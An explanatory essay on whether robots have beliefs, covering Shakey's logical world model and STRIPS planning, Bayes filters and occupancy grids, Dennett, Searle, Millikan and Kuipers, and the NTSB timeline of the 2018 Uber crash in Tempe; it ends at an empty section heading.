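Shakey was a motorised platform with a rack of electronics on top. A television camera and a range-finder sat on a head that could turn and tilt. Wire "cat-whiskers" round the edge closed switches when they touched something, and a bar at the front detected contact with an object the robot was pushing. The main programs ran on a PDP-10 computer elsewhere in the building. The computer and the robot exchanged pictures, readings and commands by radio.

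SRI made Shakey's surroundings easy for it to see. The objects were boxes and wedges painted plain red, grey or white, the lighting almost eliminated shadows, and a dark strip marked the foot of each wall.

The program stored its information about these rooms as a single list of statements in predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic. For example, INROOM(BOX2, RCLK) means that box 2 is in the room with the clock on the wall. Other statements gave an object's coordinates in feet, the likely error in those coordinates, which doors joined which rooms, and whether a door was blocked. The experiments described below started with 170 statements. Experimenters could add, look up, delete or replace a statement by typing a command.

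The programs also communicated through the list. A routine that moved the robot updated the list, and the routine that had called it checked the list before taking the next step. With a few exceptions, the called routine did not report success or failure directly to its caller. SRI chose this arrangement because most errors occur in low-level routines, which have too little information to correct them.

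### From a picture to a statement

Nilsson reprints a description of the routine that located objects. Given a rough idea of where an object was, it worked as follows:

1. Point the camera at the spot and take a coarse picture.
2. Use the list to work out where the wall meets the floor in the picture, and erase everything above that line.
3. Divide the rest into patches of constant brightness, then merge neighbouring patches that differ little along their shared edge.
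4. Score each patch on its area, shape, brightness and height in the picture, and take the best match as the floor.
5. Pick out the patches next to the floor that are most likely to be faces of the object.
6. Fit straight lines to the edge where those faces meet the floor, which gives the object's bottom corners.
7. Assume that the object rests on the floor, convert the corners to positions in feet, and write the result in the list.

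"Shakey saw the box" is a fair summary, but the resulting statement contained much less information than a person would get from looking. The list described an object's extent by a centre and a radius, so the route planner treated every box as round. The list's existing contents also affected what the robot "saw". If the robot's listed position was off by more than about a foot, step 2 could erase the wrong part of the picture.

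A simpler routine checked whether a path was clear by looking for sudden changes in brightness along it. When the team first ran it, the routine picked up the texture of the floor tiles at steep camera angles and reported an obstacle. An observer who said Shakey thought something was in the way would have correctly described the state that stopped it, even though the path was clear.

### One task, from command to corrected model

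In the first of two linked experiments, someone types an English instruction to use box 2 to block a door from the clock room. The door leads to the room that houses the PDP-10. A language program turns the instruction into the goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), where DPDPCLK is the door.

The planner was STRIPS. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described it as searching for a sequence of operators that turns the current list into one from which the goal can be proved. An operator is the planner's model of an action. It has a precondition, a list D of statements to delete and a list A of statements to add. If *S* is the current set of statements and the precondition holds, the action is expected to produce

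*S*′ = (*S* − D) ∪ A.

Going through a door requires the robot to be next to the door and the door to be clear on both sides. This action deletes the statement in the world model that the robot is in the old room and adds one that it is in the new room.

STRIPS works backwards. It first tries to prove the goal from the current list and fails, because nothing is blocking the door. It then looks for an operator that would add the missing statement, and finds the one for blocking a door. That operator requires the robot and a pushable box to be in the clock room. The box is already there but the robot isn't, so the next goal is to get the robot there. STRIPS repeats this until it reaches an action the robot can take immediately. The plan is to go to the door of the "mystery room" (the only room whose contents are listed as unknown), go through it, cross to the door of the clock room, go through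 that, and push box 2 into place.

STRIPS stored the plan with blanks in place of the names of doors and rooms. A second program, PLANEX, filled in the blanks and carried out the plan. After every action, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps could still succeed, given the current list. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed, or skip one that had by chance become unnecessary.

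SRI wrote its account of the experiment in advance, describing what should happen, and Nilsson adds that the team later ran and filmed the experiments. Once Shakey is in the mystery room, the experimenters put a box in front of the door to the clock room. The robot takes a picture, and the path routine finds the way blocked. Another vision routine works out the object's size and position, names it BOX3, and adds a statement that BOX3 is blocking the door. The next step's precondition no longer holds, so PLANEX assigns different values to the plan's parameters and sends the robot round through the computer room. Shakey enters the clock room through the door it is about to block, then pushes box 2 around another box and into place in front of that door.

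The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) says in *Shakey the robot* that Shakey could form and carry out such plans "on a very good day", over a period of hours.

### Reading a belief and changing it

Someone watching would say that Shakey saw a box in the way, realised that the door was blocked and decided to go round. Each part of this description matches something in the program: a new entry for BOX3, a statement that the door is blocked, and a plan with different doors filled in.

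In the second experiment, Shakey is now in the clock room, and the experimenters ask it to clear the door that BOX3 is blocking from the far side, out of view. STRIPS reuses the first four steps of its stored plan, and PLANEX fills them in with a route through a third room to the box. The statement about BOX3 has persisted while the camera could not see the box, and it affects where the robot goes. These same two features distinguished the robot with a map in the corridor example.

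Experimenters could also edit Shakey's world model by typing. If they replaced the statement that BOX3 blocks the door with one that the door is clear, and then asked Shakey to return to the mystery room, the planner could send the robot straight to the blocked door. SRI's reports describe no such trial, but the result is fairly predictable because the precondition for going through a door is that the model lists it as clear. The robot might then correct the false statement, since the model lists the mystery room's contents as unknown and the robot would therefore take a picture before entering.

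Changing a room's status from "unknown" to "known" would have a more surprising effect. When Shakey bumps into something in an unknown room, the program takes a picture to locate the object and adds it to the list. The program assumes that a known room contains no new objects, so after a bump there it takes a picture of a doorway or corner and corrects its estimate of the robot's position. If somebody sneaked a new box into a known room, Dennett's working rule for attributing beliefs would lead us to expect Shakey to learn about the box when it hits it. Someone who had read the list would instead expect Shakey to revise its estimate of where it is.

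Shakey's world model is about as favourable as the evidence for inner states gets. Its statements carry information, they affect what the robot does, and each one is in a known place where a person can read and change it. Bennett's warning that a belief need not be a separate item doesn't apply to these statements. Shakey is also unusual because its programmers decided in advance how it would store information and wrote programs to use it in that form.

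### Does the statement mean anything to the robot?

Shakey comes close to a literal version of Fodor's picture of beliefs as stored sentences. But one can accept that Shakey stores and uses the sentence INROOM(BOX2, RCLK) and still deny that it means anything to Shakey, since it may have meaning only for the people who wrote it.

The English-looking names do not show what the statements mean to the robot. It would have behaved the same way if the programmers had written G12 for INROOM and G47 for BOX2 throughout. Any meaning the statements have for the robot must come from how they are connected to its sensors, its movements and each other.

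Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, discusses this as the problem of "symbol grounding", the complaint that a program's symbols only purport to refer to things. He thinks this is only a practical problem for the MIT robot Cog, because anything in Cog that might count as a symbol would be grounded in Cog's interactions with the real world, as a child's symbols would be.

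This argument works better for some of Shakey's statements than for others. BOX3's position came from a picture, and a later picture could correct it. But the vision routine assumed that BOX3 was pushable, which SRI's report admits was "perhaps" optimistic. "RCLK" stood for the room with the clock on the wall, but the routine that worked out the robot's position used corners and doorways and did not search for a clock.

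The connections between statements also had gaps. SRI's researchers noticed that STRIPS could take a stored plan for pushing two objects to different places and reuse it with the same object in both blanks. The planner would then accept a plan that left one box in two places at once. The researchers fixed this by adding a condition that the two objects must differ. A person who knows what a box is would not need that condition, which is some evidence that the program's statements about boxes, before the fix, meant less than they appeared to.

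Dennett also considers John Haugeland's claim, which excluded robots, that nothing could matter to an artificial intelligence. Dennett argues that things could matter to Cog because its designers were making it responsible for its own welfare. They planned to give it built-in preferences and alarm signals so that it would learn to protect the motors sticking out of its elbows. Shakey had much less responsibility for its own welfare. It stopped when a whisker touched something and backed six inches away from an immovable object, but its programs could switch off the whisker reflex when it needed to push. It received its tasks by teletype, and they did not concern its own upkeep. So even on Dennett's reasoning, there is less reason to think that Shakey cares whether the door gets blocked than to think that things could matter to Cog.

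### Asking Shakey how it does it

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett used Shakey to ask how far we could rely on a robot's own account of its perception. He imagined asking the robot how it tells boxes from pyramids, and considered three answers it might give.

In the first answer, Shakey says that it scans the long string of digits from its camera for certain patterns, and lists them. This is true if the list matches the operations the computer performs. It would be the most complete answer but the least helpful to most listeners.

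In the second, Shakey says that it finds the boundaries between light and dark, draws lines around them in its mind's eye, and examines the corners, since a certain kind of corner indicates a box. This is true if the program computes boundaries and classifies corners, and if the listener doesn't take the drawing literally. The SRI team could watch outlines appear on a monitor, but nothing inside Shakey looked at a picture of them. Dennett pointed out that unplugging the monitor would have made no difference to the robot.

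An answer at this level can still get the process wrong. The routines in Nilsson's collection, which were meant to identify boxes and wedges, first merge patches of similar brightness and then fit straight lines. A robot running these routines would be wrong if it said that it started by drawing lines.

In the third answer, Shakey says that it doesn't know how it recognises boxes and that some things just look boxy. This would be accurate if the part of the program that produced speech had access only to the result, "box", and not to the steps that led to it. People are in much the same position when they recognise a friend's face but can't say how.

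All three answers could therefore be true of the same machine. Which one it gives depends on how much of the visual processing its speech program can access and on which words its designers supplied. A designer may choose the second answer because visitors find it easy to follow, or store "some things just look boxy" as a fixed reply to save effort. The stored reply would sound the most like a report of experience, although the program could produce it without any connection to the camera. The real Shakey was never asked such questions, and its English program turned typed instructions into goals.

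An engineer could test whether the robot's answer depended on the process it described by replacing the vision routine with one that works differently and asking again. If the robot still answers that it examines corners when it no longer does, neither answer was a report on how its vision works.

### Heterophenomenology

Dennett's interview raises the question of how a scientist should treat what a subject says about its own mind. His method is called heterophenomenology, roughly the study of how things appear to somebody else. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett describes it as an explicitly third-person approach to consciousness. The investigator records what the subject says, interprets the sounds as statements, and uses them to describe how things seem to the subject. Interpreting the sounds this way already involves taking the intentional stance, since it treats the speaker as someone with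 beliefs to express.

The investigator does not decide at this stage whether the statements are true. Dennett compared the result to a work of fiction, where a reader can say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without claiming that he existed. Subjects are the authority on how things seem to them, but not on what is going on inside them. If a volunteer says that she solved a puzzle by turning a picture round in her head, the investigator records that this is how it seemed to her. Experimenters then use reaction times and brain measurements to learn what happened, and they may find that nothing in her head was much like a turning picture.

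Dennett (1993) claimed that the method captures what cognitive scientists already do. He had earlier suggested treating consciousness as a kind of "black box" that issues introspective statements, and then asking how it connects to the other boxes in a model of the mind.

The main objection is that a record of what people say about their experience leaves out the experience itself, which is what needs explaining. The computer scientist Drew McDermott describes the general worry behind this objection, then argues against it. The worry is that it seems possible for a computer to make exactly the same sensory discriminations as a person and yet experience nothing. The philosopher Ned Block, in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, complains that consciousness is a "mongrel" notion covering very different mental properties, and that Dennett gives little clue which of them he is explaining.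 "It looks boxy to me" could likewise mean that the verdict "box" is available for speech, or that there is something it is like to see the box.

Dennett replied that the method leaves out nothing the subject could point to. If a subject believes that her experience has a quality no one else can detect, the investigator records that belief and has to explain it. If she has an experience that she doesn't believe she has, she has no more access to it than the investigator does. This defence is reasonable when the subject is a person. Critics can still say that explaining why she believes in the quality does not explain the quality itself, but both sides agree that the beliefs are hers and that her words express them.

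With Shakey, that agreement can't be taken for granted. If a programmer typed in "some things just look boxy", the investigator can still record the sentence, compare it with the mechanism, and may find it accurate. But the record would then describe how the programmer chose to present the robot, and would be no evidence that anything seems any way to Shakey. If the speech program does draw on the robot's visual states, the record shows which of those states the robot can report and how accurately. It still wouldn't show whether the robot has any experience, because the method was designed to be neutral about that.

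Dennett expected that Cog's designers would at first be able to watch its inner workings on a bank of monitors, though they would find them hard to interpret. But Cog was supposed to redesign itself as it learned, so they might eventually stop understanding what they had built. Dennett predicted that if Cog could ever hold robust conversations, its own statements would rival the monitors as a source of knowledge about "what it is doing and feeling, and why".

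The part of this prediction about what Cog is doing is plausible for a robot that has learned to talk about states its makers can't easily read, though language models complicate this because they learn to talk from human writing. But good conversation alone wouldn't show that the robot's statements were reliable. Someone would still have to change one of its inner states and check whether its statements changed to match. The part about what Cog is feeling is harder to support, because even a perfect match would show only that the robot reports its inner states correctly.

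## Mapping robots: a belief stored as a probability

Shakey's world model was a list of definite statements about rooms that its builders had mostly described in advance. Many later robots have had to map buildings themselves with error-prone sensors, so they store probabilities. Roboticists call these probabilities the robot's "belief". An engineer can read this belief off the computer, work out by hand how the next scan will change it, and predict what the robot will do. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a belief in the human sense, and much of the disagreement is about where the stored numbers get their meaning.

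### Building a map from the inside

A robot that does simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) builds a model of its surroundings and works out its own position in them at the same time. When *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016) surveyed the field, researchers had been making progress for 30 years and industry was steadily adopting their methods.

The two tasks depend on each other, as *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) explains. If a scan shows a chair two metres ahead, the robot can work out where the chair is in the building only if it knows its own position, which it finds by comparing its scans with the map.

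Counting wheel turns gives a rough position, but the errors add up. If the robot's estimate of its heading is off by one degree, after 20 metres it will be about 35 centimetres to one side of its calculated position. Its recorded position for any chair it finds there will be off by about the same amount. *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) describes the remedy. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the program uses the map to correct the robot's path. Because the program estimates the path and the map together, the chair's recorded position can also change without the robot looking at the chair again.

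Formally, the program works with

P(*x*₁ … *x*_t, *M* | *z*₁ … *z*_t, *u*₁ … *u*_t).

This is the probability of a whole path and a map, given everything the robot has sensed and done. Each *x* is the robot's position and heading at one moment, *M* is the map, each *z* is a sensor reading and each *u* is a command to the motors. Many systems look only for the single most probable path and map.

### The Bayes filter

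The problem is simpler if the robot already has a map and only needs to locate itself. *Differentiable Particle Filters* (2018) defines the robot's belief as a probability distribution over its current state, given all its observations and actions so far. The Bayes filter updates this distribution in two steps.

The motion step works out where the robot probably is after a move, before it takes a new reading:

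pred(*s*_t) = Σ p(*s*_t | *s*_{t−1}, *a*_t) × bel(*s*_{t−1})

Here bel(*s*_{t−1}) is the old belief and *a*_t is the robot's latest action. The term p(*s*_t | *s*_{t−1}, *a*_t) is the probability that this action takes the robot from the old state *s*_{t−1} to the new state *s*_t. The sum covers every old state the robot might have been in.

The measurement step then adjusts the prediction to fit the new reading:

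bel(*s*_t) = η × p(*o*_t | *s*_t) × pred(*s*_t)

The term p(*o*_t | *s*_t) is the probability of observing *o*_t if the robot is in state *s*_t. The constant η rescales the results so they add up to 1.

For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to be in the first or second section of a corridor, and it tries to drive forward by one section. One time in five, its wheels slip and it stays where it was. After this move, the probabilities for the first three sections are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The robot's camera then reports a door. Only the third section has a door, and the camera reports one nine times in ten when it is there and one time in ten when it isn't. Multiplying each section's probability by the chance of a door report there gives 0.01, 0.05 and 0.36, which rescale to about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.86. The robot now believes fairly confidently that it is in the third section, but it could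 still be wrong if the camera made a mistake.

The filter assumes that what happens next depends only on the robot's current state and command. *Belief Roadmaps with Uncertain Landmark Evanescence* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. It lets the robot discard old readings once it has used them, and the belief it keeps contains no record of why the third section came to seem likely.

A robot can store a belief of this kind in several ways. A histogram filter stores a probability for each section, a Kalman filter stores the centre and spread of a bell curve, and a particle filter stores a large set of sample positions. Two robots with roughly the same belief may therefore store very different data, which supports Bennett's warning against expecting the belief to be a separate item.

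### The occupancy grid

Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe an occupancy grid as a Bayes filter that estimates whether a given patch of space is blocked. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced the method in 1985. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes a free software library that applies it in three dimensions by dividing space into small cubes, or cells.

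Each cell starts with a probability of 0.5. When a laser beam bounces off something, the program records a hit for the cell where the beam ended and a miss for every cell the beam passed through on the way. A single hit would put the probability that a cell is blocked at 0.7, and a single miss would put it at 0.4. To combine several readings, the program uses odds, meaning the probability that the cell is blocked divided by the probability that it is free:

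new odds = old odds × *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is 0.7 for a hit and 0.4 for a miss. Each hit therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each miss multiplies them by 2/3. Two misses do not quite cancel one hit. The software stores the logarithm of the odds, so that it can add instead of multiplying.

OctoMap also distinguishes between cells that the laser has found to be free and cells that no beam has reached. A cautious planner avoids both blocked and unmapped cells, so someone watching the robot take a detour can't tell whether it has detected an obstacle or has no information about that part of the corridor. The difference shows when the robot explores, because it then needs to measure the unmapped areas.

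### A chair that is no longer there

Suppose the delivery robot gets two hits on the cell where a chair stands. The odds rise from 1 to 49/9, a probability of about 0.845. Somebody removes the chair while the robot is elsewhere. When the robot returns, its beams pass through the empty cell.

| Misses since the chair left | Odds of "blocked" | Probability of "blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.44 | 0.845 |
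| 1 | 3.63 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.418 |

If the planner avoids every cell above 0.5, it will plan a detour around empty space until the fifth miss. This is a version of the false-belief test that Thellman and Ziemke proposed. An onlooker who says "It thinks the chair is still there" correctly predicts the detour, while one who considers only the corridor itself does not.

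The robot's detour around the empty space is also better evidence of a stored state than its detour around the real chair, because the beacon-following robot with no map would drive straight through. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a robot replaying a recording of its own steering would swerve too. An engineer could check by using the basic editing functions in OctoMap's viewer to mark the cell as free, then seeing whether the robot drove straight through before it scanned the spot again.

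How long the robot will keep avoiding the spot is harder to predict from the intentional stance. Dennett's working rule is to assume that a system believes the relevant truths its experience has made available. The first beam through the empty cell arguably makes the chair's absence available, so someone following the rule might expect the robot to straighten its course immediately. It doesn't, because its update rule treats old and new readings as evidence about a world that never changes. Waiting for the fifth miss is reasonable given that assumption and such unreliable readings, but a person who knows that people move chairs would change their mind sooner.

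The robot may correct the false belief quickly. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a drone that updates its 3D map about twice a second and its planned path about ten times a second. At those rates, with one miss per map update, the false belief would last two and a half seconds, and the planner would produce about 25 paths around the missing chair. But if the planner sends the robot down another corridor to avoid the chair, no beam reaches the empty cell and the false belief can last indefinitely.

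The drone also shows that "It saw the chair, updated its map and planned a detour" is slightly wrong, because it suggests that these steps happen one after another. Gammelli and colleagues organise their textbook around a similar cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, but they point out that robots rarely run it as a single sequence. The parts work at different speeds, each using the latest information it has. The description can still correctly identify what each part contributes.

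If the chair had stood in the corridor for longer, the robot's belief would be harder to reverse. After 20 hits, it would take 42 misses to bring the cell's probability below 0.5. Hornung and colleagues cap the probability at about 0.97, so that nine misses are enough. They chose the cap by experiment, to suit places that are mostly static but occasionally change. *Belief Roadmaps with Uncertain Landmark Evanescence* deals with change more directly, by including the possibility that some landmarks have vanished in the robot's belief.

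### What the word "belief" adds

The number in the cell has several features that people expect of a belief. It carries information about the corridor, it can be wrong, and evidence changes it by a sensible rule. It persists while the chair is out of sight and affects the robot's route. It also comes in degrees, but the planner makes little use of them. Values of 0.52 and 0.97 produce the same detour, and the only difference is that the higher value takes more misses to change the route.

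These are all facts about what the number does, and roboticists could have called it something other than a belief. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott warned fellow AI researchers about misleading names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a short guide with the same title, explains that such names describe what programmers would like a program to do instead of what it does. McDermott's examples included "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes this passage and finds the same habit in IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages".

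*Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, recounts a test McDermott suggested, in which the programmer replaces a program's suggestive names with meaningless ones and checks whether it still seems impressive. One program he criticized represented the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The link looks much more dubious when STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, because the program contains nothing about happiness except the name.

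The occupancy grid does better on this test. If a programmer renames the robot's belief G1073, the number still rises when beams bounce off something in the cell and falls when they pass through, and a high value still makes the robot turn aside. Renaming it removes only the suggestion that the robot can do the other things a person with the same belief could do.

A person who believes that a chair is in the way can use that belief in many ways, such as sitting on the chair, asking who left it there, or realising that the meeting room must be a chair short. The grid has a few uses, mainly planning routes, checking lines of sight and comparing scans with the map to find the robot's position. The program updates each cell separately, and nothing in a basic grid marks several cells as parts of one chair. If someone pushes the chair a metre to the left while the robot is away, the map may for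 a while contain two obstacles, whereas a person would usually realise that the chair had moved.

What the robot "believes" can also depend on how the planner consults the map. OctoMap can be searched at several scales, and it counts a large cube as blocked if any small cube inside it is blocked. The same map can therefore show a gap beside the chair at a scale of eight centimetres but no gap at 1.28 metres. It is fair to say that the robot "believes that something is in the way" as long as the listener takes this to mean only that the map, at the scale the planner uses, marks the space as probably occupied.

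### Where the numbers get their meaning

Searle's objection would apply no matter how many uses the number had. Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, which something has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which it gets from how people use or interpret it. A dot on a road map is about a town only because people drew it and read it that way. Searle thought a computer's symbols, like the dot, have only derived intentionality.

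Searle argued in 1980 that a program cannot produce understanding just by manipulating symbols according to rules. In his thought experiment, called the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching shapes. His answers are fluent, but he doesn't understand them.

One objection is that the robot differs from the man because its numbers come from a laser and help control its wheels. Searle answered this kind of objection by imagining that some of the symbols entering the room come from a camera, and that some of those the man hands out control a robot's motors. The man is still only matching shapes, and he has no idea what they are connected to. On this view, 0.845 means "probably blocked" to the engineer who reads it but nothing to the robot.

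Searle's argument is stronger against the claim that the robot understands its map than against the claim that the map is about the corridor. The number could be about the corridor even if nothing inside the robot understands it, as long as something other than an interpreter connects the number to the corridor. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each tried to explain what this connection could be.

Dretske and Millikan both needed to explain how a state can be wrong. The number in a cell correlates with reflected laser light, but a correlation can't be mistaken. If hanging plastic also raises the number, the number correlates with plastic too. A state can be wrong only if there is something it is supposed to do, so they based content on function.

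Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because people gave it that function, and an occupancy grid represents obstacles in the same way. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that an animal's inner states can acquire functions of their own through learning, when a state comes to control movement because of what it indicates. By this standard, OctoMap's content is derived from its designers. A map that a network develops during training, without anyone programming it in, is more likely to have content of its own.

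On Millikan's theory, the content of a representation is the condition that must hold for its users to do their job in the normal way, and evolutionary or other history determines what that job is. She held that the magnets in the marine bacteria represent the direction of the low-oxygen water the bacteria need to reach, not the direction of the Earth's field. In the delivery robot, the user is the planner, which needs "blocked" cells to be places where the robot can't drive. If the robot could safely push through a hanging sheet of plastic, marking the sheet's cell "blocked" is an error, even though the sheet did reflect the laser. A glass door that lets the beam through can cause the opposite error.

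The history of a designed map includes its designers' intentions, so on Millikan's theory too its function comes at least partly from them. That history may also include something a little like natural selection preserving a useful organ, since programmers have improved OctoMap and used it in a growing number of projects since 2010, presumably because it helps robots get around. Historical theories also imply that a map with exactly the same numbers, if produced by accident, would not be about anything, although it would steer the robot just as well. The history therefore matters for what the map means, but not for predicting what the robot will do next.

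Dennett denied that human beliefs have any original intentionality that robots lack. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagined someone who wants to survive into the 25th century in a hibernation capsule and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with rival robots for centuries without instructions, so it forms goals that its builder never thought of. On Searle's view, its beliefs and goals derive all their intentionality from the builder. But Dennett argued, following Richard Dawkins, that natural selection designed people in a similar way, as survival machines for their genes, so if the robot's content is derived because the robot was designed, human content is derived too.

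Searle can reply that natural selection has no intentions, so people cannot derive theirs from it. Dennett agreed that evolution has no foresight, and concluded that real content can emerge from a process that understands nothing. His argument gives a good reason not to dismiss a robot's states just because somebody designed them. It gives much weaker support for calling the numbers in an occupancy grid beliefs, because the robot guarding the capsule has far more connected states and has to look after itself.

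Another example in Dennett's essay, a drinks machine built to accept American quarters, is closer to the grid. The machine also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, but it becomes correct if the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect those coins. The grid software is as easy to reassign as the thermostat that could control a water tank. On a stocktaking robot, "blocked" could mean "shelf full".

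It can also be unclear which place a belief is about. McCarthy discusses a story of Dennett's in which Tom carves his initials on the men's room wall of a pizza parlour in Riverside. His friends then drug him and take him to another branch in Westwood. When he wakes up there, his belief that he carved his initials on the men's room wall could be a true one about Riverside or a false one about Westwood. McCarthy replied that the question breaks the "design rules" for the word "about". The same question would arise if someone switched off the delivery robot and carried it to an identical corridor one floor up. McCarthy's answer seems sensible here, because the robot's motion step predicts the robot's position from its own actions and does not account for it being carried.

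### Kuipers's trackers

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers proposed a way for a robot to connect its symbols to the things they refer to through its own interaction with the world. *Drinking from the firehose of experience* (Kuipers 2008) begins by noting that two ordinary colour cameras produce more than 440 million bits a second, far more than a program can store or reason about. Kuipers's solution is the "tracker", which links a symbol to a changing region of the incoming data, such as the part of the image that shows a pedestrian. The tracker keeps the symbol's description of the pedestrian's position and shape up to date. In *Consciousness*, an earlier version of the proposal, a tracker that loses its target predicts where the target will be and tries to find it again.

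Kuipers's mapping robots give symbols to places in a similar way. The robot moves until it reaches a spot that its control rules can reliably find, such as a point equally far from several obstacles. It then follows a wall or the middle of a corridor to the next such spot, and stores the spots and routes as symbols in a map. What a symbol refers to depends on where the control rules take the robot, so nobody has to assign it a meaning.

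Pierce and Kuipers tested whether a simulated robot could learn these control rules without being told what its sensors and motors did. The robot first moved at random and grouped sensors that gave similar readings. It used these similarities to work out how the sensors were arranged, then worked out how each motor command changed the readings. It looked for features of the readings that its commands changed predictably, and used them to build rules for approaching particular spots and following walls.

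This answers part of Searle's complaint, because no designer told the robot what each symbol stood for. Kuipers also points out that people are "born locked inside our own skulls" and receive only coded signals along their nerves, so whatever makes their thoughts refer to things must work without direct access to the world. This is a good reply to the view that indirect access rules out reference. But Searle could say that the man in the room might follow the rules for a tracker too, and the comparison with people does not identify what would be enough for reference in people or robots.

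Kuipers also concludes that meanings lie in the model the agent builds and not in the external world, which is harder to accept. In the moved-chair example, the cell is wrong because the corridor is empty. The cell can be wrong only if it is about the corridor, and not just about the robot's model of it. Kuipers does give the world a role, since he says that plans and predictions fail when the model diverges from the world and that the senses help correct the model.

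In the earlier paper, Kuipers goes further and claims that a robot would really be conscious if its inner workings matched his full model, which includes trackers, a rich stream of sensor data and a reasoning system. He admits that the model would not reveal what it feels like to be that robot. His account of reference gives little support to the claim that the robot would be conscious, because a tracker could follow a pedestrian whether or not the robot experienced anything.

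Trackers could still give a robot a belief that the basic grid lacks. If its programmers connected the tracker to the map, a robot that tracked the chair as a single object could mark the chair's old position as empty as soon as it saw the chair somewhere else. To test this, an experimenter could move the chair while the robot was away and let the robot see it in its new place before the old place came into view. A robot with only the grid should still plan a detour around the old place. Planning a route straight through it would be some evidence that the robot had registered that the chair had moved.

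## The Uber test car in Tempe: what a machine perceived before a crash

Like Kuipers's robots, a self-driving car has to keep track of the moving things around it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, tracked a pedestrian badly and killed her. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, hit her at 39 mph. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

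The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the data the software had recorded and published a timeline of how the software classified Herzberg at each moment, the path it predicted for her and what it planned to do. Readers can therefore compare what people said the car perceived with the internal states that steered it.

### How the software predicted where things would go

The car had a laser scanner (lidar) on its roof, radars on all sides and several cameras. The software combined their readings and classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

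The software assigned each object a presumed goal based on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to travel along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The software also used each object's tracking history, the places where it had previously detected the object.

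According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using this history whenever an object's class changed. It then based its next prediction on the new class and current position, as if the object had just appeared.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one, which the NTSB attributes to her being away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not allow for jaywalkers. But given the rule about history, classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped her only if the classification had lasted.

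### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar) | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the left lane | none |
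| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the wheel |

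Judging by the road's dimensions, Herzberg walked about 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, or roughly 1.6 metres a second. If the software had kept two of her positions, recorded a second apart, and assumed that she would keep walking, it could have predicted a likely collision about four seconds before impact. But each time it reclassified her, it dropped her earlier positions from the calculation, which prevented this prediction.

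The lost history doesn't explain everything. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the class stayed at "bicycle", so the software had up to a second of history. Herzberg moved about a metre and a half sideways in that time, but the software kept predicting that the bicycle was travelling along the left lane. The goal it assigned to a bicycle in a lane apparently outweighed the evidence that this one was crossing.

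That second was also the last in which the car could have stopped within its normal limits. The software could decelerate by at most 7 metres per second squared and increase that deceleration by at most 5 metres per second cubed, so it needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second, the car would cover about 26 metres in that time and slow to 15 metres per second. It would then need another 15²/(2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop, for a total of 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when it first classed Herzberg as a bicycle, and about 28 metres away when it registered something partly in its lane.

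At 1.2 seconds, the software predicted a collision that it could not avoid within those limits. This triggered what Uber called "action suppression". The software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began. When it ended, the software still did not brake hard, because its designers allowed full braking only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would just make one less severe.

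### What "saw" and "did not recognize" get right

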